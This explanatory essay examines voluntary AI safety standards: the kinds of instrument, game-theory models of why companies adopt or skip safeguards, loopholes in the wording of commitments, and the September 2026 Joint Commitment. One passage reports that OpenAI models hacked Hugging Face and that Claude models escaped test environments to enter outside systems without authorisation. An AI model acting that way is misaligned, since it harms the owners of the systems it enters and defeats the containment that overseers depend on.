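# Opt-in AI safety standards: how companies choose which to adopt, and where voluntary adoption fails

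## What opt-in AI safety standards are

An opt-in, or voluntary, AI safety standard is a published set of requirements for limiting the harm an AI system can do, which an organisation may adopt or ignore without legal penalty. The most important organisations here are the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and some others. Since 2023 these companies have made several sets of safety promises, published their own rulebooks, and reported results on safety tests that they mostly chose themselves. In the European Union, the AI Act gives part of this legal backing. In the United States, President Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Much of AI safety there therefore depends on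 the companies' own promises.

Whether such promises do any good depends on their counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what adopters did and what they would have done without the standard. A company's signature is poor evidence of this effect. If a company has already decided to test its next model for knowledge of biological weapons, signing a pledge to run that test won't change what it does, even though it will comply fully.

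### Kinds of standard

A technical standard is a document that sets rules or characteristics for repeated use, such as the pitch of a screw thread or the force a helmet must absorb. A recognised body usually approves it after its members reach consensus.

Some standards, called interface standards, exist so that products from different makers work together. One example is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024. It sets the format in which an AI model exchanges messages with an outside tool such as a calendar or a database. A developer that ignores a popular interface standard loses access to everything built for it, so these standards tend to be self-enforcing, meaning that each adopter wants to keep following the standard as long as the others do.

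Safety standards limit harm, and companies have less incentive to follow them than other kinds of standards. An AI example is the red-teaming commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the text of the commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Companies undertake to have internal and external testers attack each major release, looking for ways it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. Much of the damage from skipping this work would fall on people other than the developer and its customers. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that does not enter the company's own accounts. A developer can also free-ride by enjoying the public trust that its rivals' safety efforts earn for the whole industry while spending nothing itself.

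Safety standards also differ in whether they prescribe procedures (process standards) or results (performance standards). As an example of a procedure, under the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, each company sets up a board committee to read auditors' reports. A company can do this faithfully and still release a dangerous model. The nearest AI example of a performance standard is a clause in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in which signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below a threshold. Each company sets its own threshold, which makes the promise less demanding.

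None of the eight instruments in the table below sets a numerical limit on how often a model may misbehave. This is partly because a performance standard needs an agreed measurement before it can set a limit, and nobody has settled how to measure misbehavior. The 2023 White House text acknowledges that safety evaluation is still "an open area of scientific inquiry".

### Five things people call a standard

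People use the word "standard" for at least five different things, and adopting one can mean anything from undergoing a long outside inspection to signing a document.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard in the strict sense, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It requires a company to have an "AI management system", which means the company must write an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems its audits find. A company can follow the standard on its own or pay an accredited certification firm to inspect its arrangements and issue a certificate. Anthropic had obtained one by January 2025. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI work and does not certify individual models.

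The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 at the direction of Congress. The framework groups the work of handling AI risk under four headings (govern, map, measure, manage) and lists desirable outcomes under each. Under "map", for instance, an organisation should have written down what a system is for and whom it might affect. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework. Organisations that adopt it use as much of it as they like and decide whether to announce that they use it.

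Signed commitments are lists of promises, usually brokered by a government and often announced at a summit. A company becomes a signatory by publicly agreeing to the list, and that alone counts as adoption. Companies also sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, but this code is tied to duties that the AI Act places on every company offering a general-purpose model in the EU. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet those duties, while other companies have to show it some other way. This comes close to a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from some liability if it follows a named standard.

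A safety benchmark is a fixed test, with a scoring rule, meant to measure how safely an AI model behaves. Anyone can issue one. HarmBench, which academic researchers and the non-profit Center for AI Safety released in 2024, measures how often a model complies with several hundred harmful requests. A developer adopts a benchmark by running it and publishing the score, typically in a system card, the report it publishes with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. A benchmark by itself has no pass mark, so someone, usually the developer, has to decide which scores are acceptable for release, for example that a model may go on sale if it complies 5% of the time but not 20%.

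A company safety framework is a developer's own published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, are early examples. Here the issuer and the adopter are the same company. The Seoul commitments gave these documents a common outline in May 2024, when signatories promised to publish, before the next summit in France:

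- thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, with an explanation of how the company chose them and examples of situations that would cross them;
- the safeguards that are to keep risks below those thresholds;
- the procedure the company will follow if a model reaches one.

The signatories kept the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public.

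People confuse these five things partly because they fit inside one another. For example, a developer that signed at Seoul committed to publishing a framework, and the framework names a capability, such as help with cyberattacks. Staff run a benchmark for that capability and publish the score in the system card. Later, a certification firm may confirm that they followed the company's own testing procedure. All of this can happen as promised while the company itself sets the threshold, picks the benchmark and interprets the score.

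### What "voluntary" means

No authority punishes a company for staying out of a voluntary standard, and usually none punishes a signatory for falling short. The lack of penalties for falling short gets less attention, but it probably matters more once the large developers have all signed something. A company that lies about its conduct may still violate general laws against deceiving consumers or investors. Some standards have also gained legal backing. The EU code is based on the AI Act, and a California statute has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026.

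The Joint Commitment is typical of opt-in standards. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the president suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. The accord allows for its steps to be made law later. Similarly, companies intended the 2023 White House commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

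Even a signatory that means to comply may not have to do much. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text of the Paris Call, which governments and AI companies signed in November 2026. In it, developers agree to support evaluation of their models by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer whose existing practice is to admit no outside evaluators could argue that it has nothing to change. The next promise is firmer, committing developers to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, without a "where appropriate" qualifier. The French safety group CeSIA nonetheless judged that the call as a whole lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

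The range of models a standard covers can matter as much as its wording. Where the 2023 White House commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which the text says includes GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means the summer of 2023, the commitments cover nearly every large model released since. If the frontier moves with each release, a developer in second place can keep releasing models indefinitely without any of them being covered. Developers that follow the leader seem free to adopt either reading, and the text doesn't name anyone to decide between them.

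A scheme without penalties is prone to moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard means that members do less than they promised because nobody can see or punish the shortfall. Adverse selection means that the scheme attracts companies with the most to hide, because membership makes them look like the rest. A common remedy for both is the third-party audit, in which an outside organisation checks a company's claims. Under the Joint Commitment, each company is to engage an independent external auditor to assess whether its internal controls work. According to Rugaber and colleagues, a committee of the company's own board then evaluates the auditor's reports. That could make directors better informed, but what outsiders learn depends on how much the company publishes.

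### The main instruments, 2023 to December 2026

| Instrument and date | Issuer | Signatories | What adopters are to do | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, January 2023 | NIST (US) | No signing; open to anyone | Govern, map, measure and manage AI risks | None |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | US government | 7 companies at launch, 16 by July 2024 | Keep eight promises, among them outside red-teaming and public reports on new models | None |
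| ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 | ISO and IEC | No signing; certification available | Run a management system for AI | Optional audit by a certification firm |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | 16 companies at launch | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds; hold back models that exceed them | Companies' own public reporting |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | European Commission | About two dozen companies by August 2025 | Follow chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security | EU AI Office, under the AI Act |
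| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | White House | 6 companies | Set up internal controls, an external audit and a board committee | The external auditor; no enforcement mechanism announced |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | French presidency | 9 companies and 9 states on 10 November | Disclose known risks, be able to shut models down, share information on incidents | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
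| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Ditchley Foundation (UK) | Contributors named, no signatories announced | Weigh decisions against ten principles | None |

The counts go out of date quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society bodies as of 9 November, and says the call remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list from a day later adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

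The Dumfries House Principles are the loosest entry, and it is doubtful whether they count as a standard. King Charles gathered leading figures from the AI sector at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks that produced the ten principles, described in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for prudence at the frontier, for human accountability and for a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a company had breached a principle of prudence. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names contributors from companies including Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and states that the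 principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said engineers are responsible for putting them into practice, starting with who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

Adding up the signatures in the table would overstate how much companies have promised. The Seoul text lists "current best practices" that signatories affirm, and these repeat all eight of the White House commitments from the year before, often in the same words. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had already signed those, so their new commitments at Seoul were the safety framework and its thresholds.

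The eight promises also differ greatly in how much they demand. One is to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change, which a company hoping to sell AI to hospitals and energy firms would want to do anyway. Another is to guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The text describes these as "core intellectual property", and a developer already has strong commercial reasons to protect them from theft. A promise to invite outsiders to attack a model and to publish what they find could change a company's behavior much more, since the results may embarrass the company or delay a release.

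## When adopting a safety standard pays

A company deciding whether to adopt a safety standard can compare what adoption costs with what it brings in. The cost includes staff time, computing power and perhaps a later release. Part of the gain is a private return, meaning anything that goes to the adopter alone, such as extra sales, a better reputation, lower liability or a smaller risk of regulation. The company also receives its own share of the safety benefit. If a safeguard makes a public backlash against AI less likely, every developer gains a little, including the one that paid for it. A company that looks only at its own accounts adopts when

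private return + own share of the safety benefit > cost.

The rest of the safety benefit goes to rivals and the public and is not part of the condition. A standard can therefore be worth its cost to society as a whole but not to any individual company that might adopt it.

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung point out in an essay on standards for advanced AI that a precise shared text makes a safety practice easier to adopt, because a company can copy the practice instead of working it out alone. A commenter on the essay, who had earlier written a report on AI standards, replied that standards rarely influence the leading companies, since good practice usually starts with them and spreads to everyone else. Adopting a standard takes these companies little effort, so it is weak evidence that the standard changed what they do.

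Interface standards satisfy the condition more easily because their private return grows with the number of other adopters. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, compares this effect to learning a language, which becomes more useful as more people speak it. Someone who refuses to learn the language gains almost nothing from others speaking it. A popular format such as the Model Context Protocol is self-enforcing for the same reason.

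A company benefits when others adopt a costly safety standard, whether or not it adopts the standard itself. Each new adopter adds to that benefit but gives the remaining companies no additional reason to join. Game theorists class the choice of an interface as a coordination game and the choice of a costly safeguard as a mixed-motive game, because in the latter each player wants the others to cooperate but would rather not do so itself.

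### Six developers and one safeguard

Suppose six developers can each adopt a safeguard that costs the adopter 10 and is worth 4 to every developer, including the adopter. A developer that adopts alone pays 10 and receives 4, for a net loss of 6. If all six adopt, each pays 10 and receives 24, for a net gain of 14. But any one of them could then drop out, saving 10 and losing only the 4 that its own safeguard was worth to it.

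The developers could also form an agreement. Each would decide for itself whether to join, and the members would then decide together whether to carry out the safeguard. The table shows the gains if they carry it out.

| Members | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 42 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 56 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
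| 6 | 14 | none outside | 84 |

The only stable group has three members. A fourth developer gains 12 by staying outside and would gain only 6 by joining, so it stays out. If one of the three leaves, the remaining two would each lose 2 by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left gets 0 instead of 2. If a member leaves a group of four, the other three continue, and its gain rises from 6 to 12. The agreement therefore delivers a total gain of 42 out of a possible 84, and the three outsiders get 36 of it.

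The economist Scott Barrett devised the model behind this example for treaties between states, which nobody can force to sign. In the version in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998), the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of a safeguard divided by its value to one member. Here 10 divided by 4 is 2.5, so three developers join. The size of the industry doesn't affect the result, so with sixty developers, three would still join and the other fifty-seven would benefit without joining.

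Barrett also found that agreements of this kind attract the fewest members where there is most to gain. If each adoption is worth 9 to every developer and still costs the adopter 10, the stable group shrinks to two, and all six developers together gain 88 out of a possible 264. If each adoption is worth 4 but costs 21, all six adopt the safeguard, because if anyone left, the other five would lose money and the scheme would collapse. Each developer then gains only 3, for a total of 18. Full membership can therefore be a sign that there was little to gain. Barrett had already concluded from two different models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such agreements do little when many countries share a resource.

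The example assumes that the six developers are identical, that each extra safeguard is worth as much as the one before, and that everyone can see who has adopted. It also assumes that members do what they agreed to do, that nobody pays anyone else to join, and that no adopter loses customers to a rival that skipped the safeguard and released its model sooner. Barrett warned against applying the theory carelessly to companies because, unlike states, they can sign contracts that courts will enforce. The White House and Seoul commitments are public pledges, not contracts between developers, so comparing them to treaties seems fair.

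The 84 also leaves out harm to the public. It counts only what the six companies could gain, and a safeguard against an AI-assisted attack would mostly protect other people. If each safeguard also spared the public a loss of 100, the public would lose 300 because three safeguards are missing, but no developer in the example would act differently.

Real developers differ in size, so one of them can have reason to adopt a safeguard without any agreement. Suppose the safeguard is worth 12 to the largest developer, which has the most sales to lose in a backlash, and 4 to each of the other five. The largest adopts it alone and gains a net 2, while the others gain 4 each without adopting it themselves. The economist Mancur Olson called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small", a phrase he repeats when summarising his theory in *collective action* (Olson 2008).

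However, the largest developer will only pay for safeguards that are worth more to it than they cost. If a further safeguard costs 10 and is worth 6 to the largest developer and 2 to each of the five others, it would bring the industry 16, yet no company would pay for it. A large company that outspends its rivals on safety may therefore be acting in its own interest, and may still be spending less than would be best even for the industry.

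### Private returns and clubs

Without a private return, a developer that adopts alone loses 6, so any return above 6 makes adoption worthwhile whatever the others do. With a return of 7, each developer gains 1 by adopting alone and 21 if all six adopt. All six therefore sign and comply. Since none of them gives anything up, their signatures don't show whether any developer would accept a loss for the sake of others.

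Smaller private returns may not help. With a return of 3, two members are enough to gain from the agreement, so the stable group falls from three to two and the industry ends up with fewer safeguards than before. This result depends on the assumption that members keep to the agreement whenever they jointly gain from it, so it is not a reliable prediction for real companies. But it shows that an incentive smaller than the full gap does not necessarily increase adoption.

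Whether the standard changed anything depends on where the return of 7 comes from. If it comes from the safeguard itself, for example because better security protects a model's weights from theft, the developers would have installed the safeguard without a standard. If only companies that hold the standard's label receive the return, the standard caused the adoption. All six signatories comply in both cases, so an outsider can't tell from compliance alone whether the standard had any effect.

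*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) applies the theory of voluntary programmes as clubs to environmental standards. A club good is one that non-members can be kept from using, and that one member can use without leaving less for the others. In a voluntary programme, the club good is the brand name. A company earns the right to use it by doing something costly that benefits the public, and can then show customers, regulators and neighbours that it is a member. Potoski and Prakash credit the programme only with what a company does beyond what it would have done for private benefits alone.

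They tested the theory on ISO 14001, an environmental standard that, like ISO/IEC 42001, requires a management system rather than a particular result. Setting up such a system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. To find out what the brand was worth, they interviewed managers at three certified plants and nine environmental regulators. One plant flew an ISO 14001 flag, but only one of the three managers described certification as a signal to consumers, and another doubted that consumers recognised it. All nine regulators knew the standard and saw it as a sign of some commitment. A label can therefore have value even if consumers have never heard of it, provided that others who matter to the company, such as regulators, have.

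The 2013 review by Potoski and Prakash describes how clubs fail. Strict rules make the label more valuable but discourage companies from joining, while lax rules attract members but make the label less valuable. A growing membership makes the label better known, but once every company belongs, the label no longer distinguishes any of them. AI commitments may already be close to that point. If two developers both signed at Seoul, the signatures don't help a customer choose between them. Members may also use the label without doing the required work, which is why clubs need some mix of audits, disclosure and penalties. Sponsors can quietly weaken the rules once the label has earned its reputation. Even if every member keeps its promises, the audience may not care enough to reward them.

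A company captures the full reputational gain from adopting a standard only when outsiders can tell it apart from other companies. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, describes industries where they can't, so an accident at one firm damages every firm's reputation, as chemical companies found after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Good conduct by one firm then improves the reputation of the whole industry, including free riders. In the six-developer example, all six adopt the standard if each adopter keeps its entire reputation gain of 7. If that gain is instead spread evenly across the six companies, the adopter gets a little more than 1, and adopting alone still loses money.

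### Why good compliance proves little

A high rate of compliance is hard to interpret when companies choose which promises to make. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this problem for treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, arguing that states mostly sign treaties that ask for small departures from what they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little, because states mostly keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes breaches.

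They illustrate the point with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and at fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. To learn anything from the mistakes, she would have to account for how hard the pieces were.

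The treaty equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating that baseline from conditions at signing or from the trend in the years before, and admit that both methods are crude. For an AI pledge, this means finding out which tests a developer ran before it signed and whether it was adding more each year.

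Deeper agreements also need more enforcement. Downs and colleagues modeled two countries that each charge 100% tariffs when they do not cooperate. As the agreed tariff cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut holds if the victim of cheating responds by suspending the treaty for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Unenforced promises should therefore tend to be shallow, unless the signatories have private reasons to keep them.

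Downs and colleagues concede that their argument is weaker if most of the situations that treaties deal with are coordination games, because states then have little reason to cheat and good compliance without enforcement would be unsurprising. They could not settle how common such situations are. They also had to account for three arms agreements from the end of the Cold War that made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, including the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe. They replied that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the old trend was no longer a fair baseline. That may be right, but it shows how much the verdict on a treaty can depend on a guess about what would have happened without it. AI pledges are similarly hard to judge because testing methods and commercial pressures have changed quickly since 2023.

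### What models of AI races add

In the six-developer example, a safeguard costs money but doesn't slow development. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which safeguards also slow developers down. Two developers compete over many rounds. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, at a cost, or skips them and moves faster. They share a small market income along the way, in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

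The outcome depends on the probability of disaster and on how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions. In the main example, careless development is 1.5 times as fast. If both developers are careless, each can expect 1.5 times the payoff they would get if both were careful, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Both therefore do better being careless when the risk is below one third. Above a risk of about 78%, caution prevails without intervention. Between those figures, both would be better off careful, but a developer that skips precautions against a careful rival takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads in the model.

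Han and colleagues then let the developers make a commitment before the race, which binds only if both agree. If a developer commits and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows it down. A developer that declines to commit faces no penalty for carelessness. To see which strategies last, the researchers simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better.

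In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to commit, take precautions only if the rival also commits, and punish rivals who break their commitment. Open risk-takers cannot exploit players who follow this strategy, because those players skip precautions when a rival does not commit. When the risk was low, a penalty on all careless development suppressed risk-taking, but commitments did not. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage of commitments, because the pair gains by racing when the risk is low.

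These results give little support to the pledges AI companies have made. The commitments in the model are binding, and the penalty in the main example is severe, cutting a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful rival. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, players who committed and then cheated began to appear. When the outside institution's penalty was half as large, commitments did less to reduce carelessness in the middle range. The model also counts only the racers' winnings, so careless racing comes out as the better outcome at a 30% risk of disaster. Few members of the public would accept that risk if the disaster could affect them.

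LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, looked at a different obstacle, the number of people who have to cooperate. Their players are AI researchers in groups of up to twenty. Each can give something up to follow an ethical guideline. The group is safe if enough members do this; otherwise, there is some chance that every member loses part of what they have. As in the race model, players tend to imitate whoever does better.

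Cooperation spread most easily when groups were small, cooperating cost little, and players thought failure was likely and serious. If a group of four needs two cooperators and one other member already cooperates, your decision determines whether the group succeeds. Paying a tenth of your wealth then makes sense if failure would cost you half of it on average. Likewise, the three members in Barrett's model stay because each knows the scheme would end without it. In a large group, your decision almost never determines the outcome, and those who don't pay end up with more.

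LaCroix and Mohseni draw practical advice from this, such as starting with a few modest demands and not bundling many into one agreement. The 2023 White House commitments instead put eight promises in a single text, though several required very little of the signatories. The advice is limited because LaCroix and Mohseni assume, as they note in a footnote, that anyone who says they will cooperate does so. Their model can therefore explain why companies sign, but not whether they keep their word. Easy demands also attract signatures partly because they change so little, a trade-off that Downs and colleagues identified.

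### When reputation and repeated dealings are enough

One objection is that a developer that breaks a promise this year has to deal with the same rivals, customers and officials next year. In the six-developer example, suppose all six adopt the standard each year and agree to stop forever if anyone drops out. A developer that drops out gains 20 that year instead of 14, then nothing after that. It should stay unless it values next year's gains at less than 30% of this year's.

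Barrett accepted this reasoning but doubted the threat behind it. Once one company has dropped out, all six would be better off forgiving it and starting again, and since they can talk to each other, they probably would. A developer that foresees this has little reason to fear punishment. Barrett therefore looked for a punishment that the others would want to carry out. In his solution, the offender makes amends by adopting the safeguard alone for a period, while the others suspend theirs and get 4 each from the offender's. Forgiving at once would give them only 2 each in an industry of three, so they would punish, but 14 each in an industry of six, so they would forgive. With these numbers, repeated dealings can keep a whole industry using the safeguard only if it has at most three companies.

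Communities have sometimes enforced costly rules without a state. Lenox mentions New England lobstermen who cut the buoys from overfishers' traps, and eleventh-century Maghribi merchants who shunned traders who broke their commercial code. In both cases members could see who had broken the rules, and the punishment hurt the offender far more than the members who imposed it. Companies today have fewer options because, as Lenox notes, antitrust law forbids them to boycott a competitor together, and a member of a voluntary scheme can escape its penalties by leaving. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that US law gives genuine standard-setting special antitrust protection. This makes it safer for developers to write rules together, but it probably wouldn't cover a joint boycott of a developer that broke them.

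Customers can threaten to punish a breach more credibly than rivals can. A business that moves its account to another developer gives up little if the products are similar, so it has no reason to forgive. This threat can sustain a costly standard only if customers can see the breach, trace it to one company, care about it, and have another developer to switch to. The developer must also expect to need those customers for years. In the race that Han and colleagues modelled, the final prize is 10,000, while the two developers share only 400 in ordinary income along the way. A developer that sees its position this way will not worry much about losing customers next year.

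These conditions favour some safety promises over others. If a developer leaks business customers' files after promising to keep them private, those customers suffer directly and can leave. But a developer can skip a promised test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the product will work as well as before, so its customers may never find out.

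## Who writes a standard and who signs it

Developers often help write the safety standards they sign, which lets them make the standards easier to meet. Their involvement is useful because they know which tests exist, how long the tests take and which safeguards would ruin a product. But they can also use that knowledge to steer a standard towards what they already do. An outsider reading a weak clause usually can't tell whether a stronger one would have been unworkable or whether developers just didn't want it.

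### What the wording leaves out

Companies have reason to prefer process standards, because they control their procedures better than they control their models. A developer can be sure of hiring a tester, but not that next year's model will refuse to help a hacker. For example, the preamble to the July 2023 White House text gives companies "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before release, but the eight numbered commitments are narrower. They include red-teaming, yet none requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing.

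The same text includes a promise to label AI-generated pictures and sound. It covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark or other labelling method, and it sets no deadline for developing one. A company could spend years working on a watermark while releasing video generators that label nothing. The promise also excludes the default voices of AI assistants and all written text. Some of these exceptions are sensible, since people can recognise an obvious cartoon without a watermark.

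Qualifiers such as "where appropriate" can be sensible too, because a flat rule that outsiders must test every model would also apply to trivial updates. The EU Code of Practice deals with this problem more precisely than the Paris Call does. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to bring in independent evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or unless they searched early and found nobody qualified. A regulator can check whether a company advertised for evaluators much more easily than it can check whether the company was right to think outside testing inappropriate.

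A scope clause can exclude some models from a standard entirely. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, signed in September 2023. Few of them made models near the frontier, so the July wording would have covered almost nothing they released. The September version covered models more powerful than each company's own best model.

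Suppose overall capability could be measured by a single score, and the leading developer's best model scored 100 while a follower's best scored 60. If the frontier in the July wording moves with each release, the follower can release a model scoring 95 without outside red-teaming or a public report. The September wording covers that model because it scores above the follower's previous best. But neither wording covers the leader's next model if it scores 99, perhaps as a cheaper version that many more people will use.

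Both wordings compare models by overall ability. A small model trained on biology data could be the best in the world at designing viruses and still fall outside both, because it is poor at other tasks such as writing essays and code. The July promises on red-teaming and reporting also apply only to public releases, so a company could run a dangerous model internally without breaking them.

A finished standard rarely shows who asked for each omission, but the drafting of the EU Code is easier to trace. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and they published several drafts after taking comments from nearly a thousand participants. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The final list has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear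 weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the experts. That access was an advantage, but it doesn't prove that lobbying removed discrimination from the list. Discrimination may have been removed because the AI Act limits these duties to risks specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too.

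### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The companies themselves largely wrote the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The US government had considered its own versions earlier in the year. In May 2026 the White House was preparing an executive order to create some oversight of powerful new models, without a licensing regime. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks persuaded it to drop the plan, Semafor reported, although OpenAI had supported the order. One worry, according to Fortune (2026), was that a later administration could easily make the voluntary procedure mandatory. A company that expects this may resist even an optional scheme that places little burden on it today.

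In August, officials invited companies to review a draft framework for vetting models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Participation was to be voluntary and the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so only companies that took part would know what it required.

By then AI models had begun breaking into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic later reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without authorisation. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta also disclosed a testing incident. A promise limited to public releases would do little about incidents like these, which began in testing.

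The incidents strengthened calls to slow frontier development. Duball describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the most vocal of the developers making these calls. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day, while company leaders were meeting President Trump at the White House, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

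*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord that came out of that meeting to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who had sat together at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, where Huang helped gather support. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. These details, compiled in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026), come from unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico.

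The accord fits on one page, with a second for signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
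2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they uncover.

Because the first layer includes training, it covers more than the 2023 promises about public releases. It is still a process standard, so it doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models.

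The voluntary accord on AI standards gives no signatory a right to inspect a rival, and every report under the four layers goes to the company's own board. Trump nevertheless told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and they may learn something about one another's controls at those meetings.

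Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. The accord's focus on frontier models doesn't explain very well who signed, since Microsoft and Amazon both train large models and Nvidia is much better known for its chips.

Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of the accord's steps. OpenAI, for example, had made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee in 2024. The accord overlaps more with the EU Code, whose safety chapter commits signatories to give a board committee or similar body oversight of the most serious risks, to make particular people responsible for managing them, and to provide internal assurance that the process works, with external assurance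 where appropriate. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had signed that chapter in 2025. For these four, the accord's main addition was probably an unconditional commitment to an external auditor. Meta and Nvidia, one of whose chief executives drafted the accord, had not signed the chapter, so the accord may have changed more for them.

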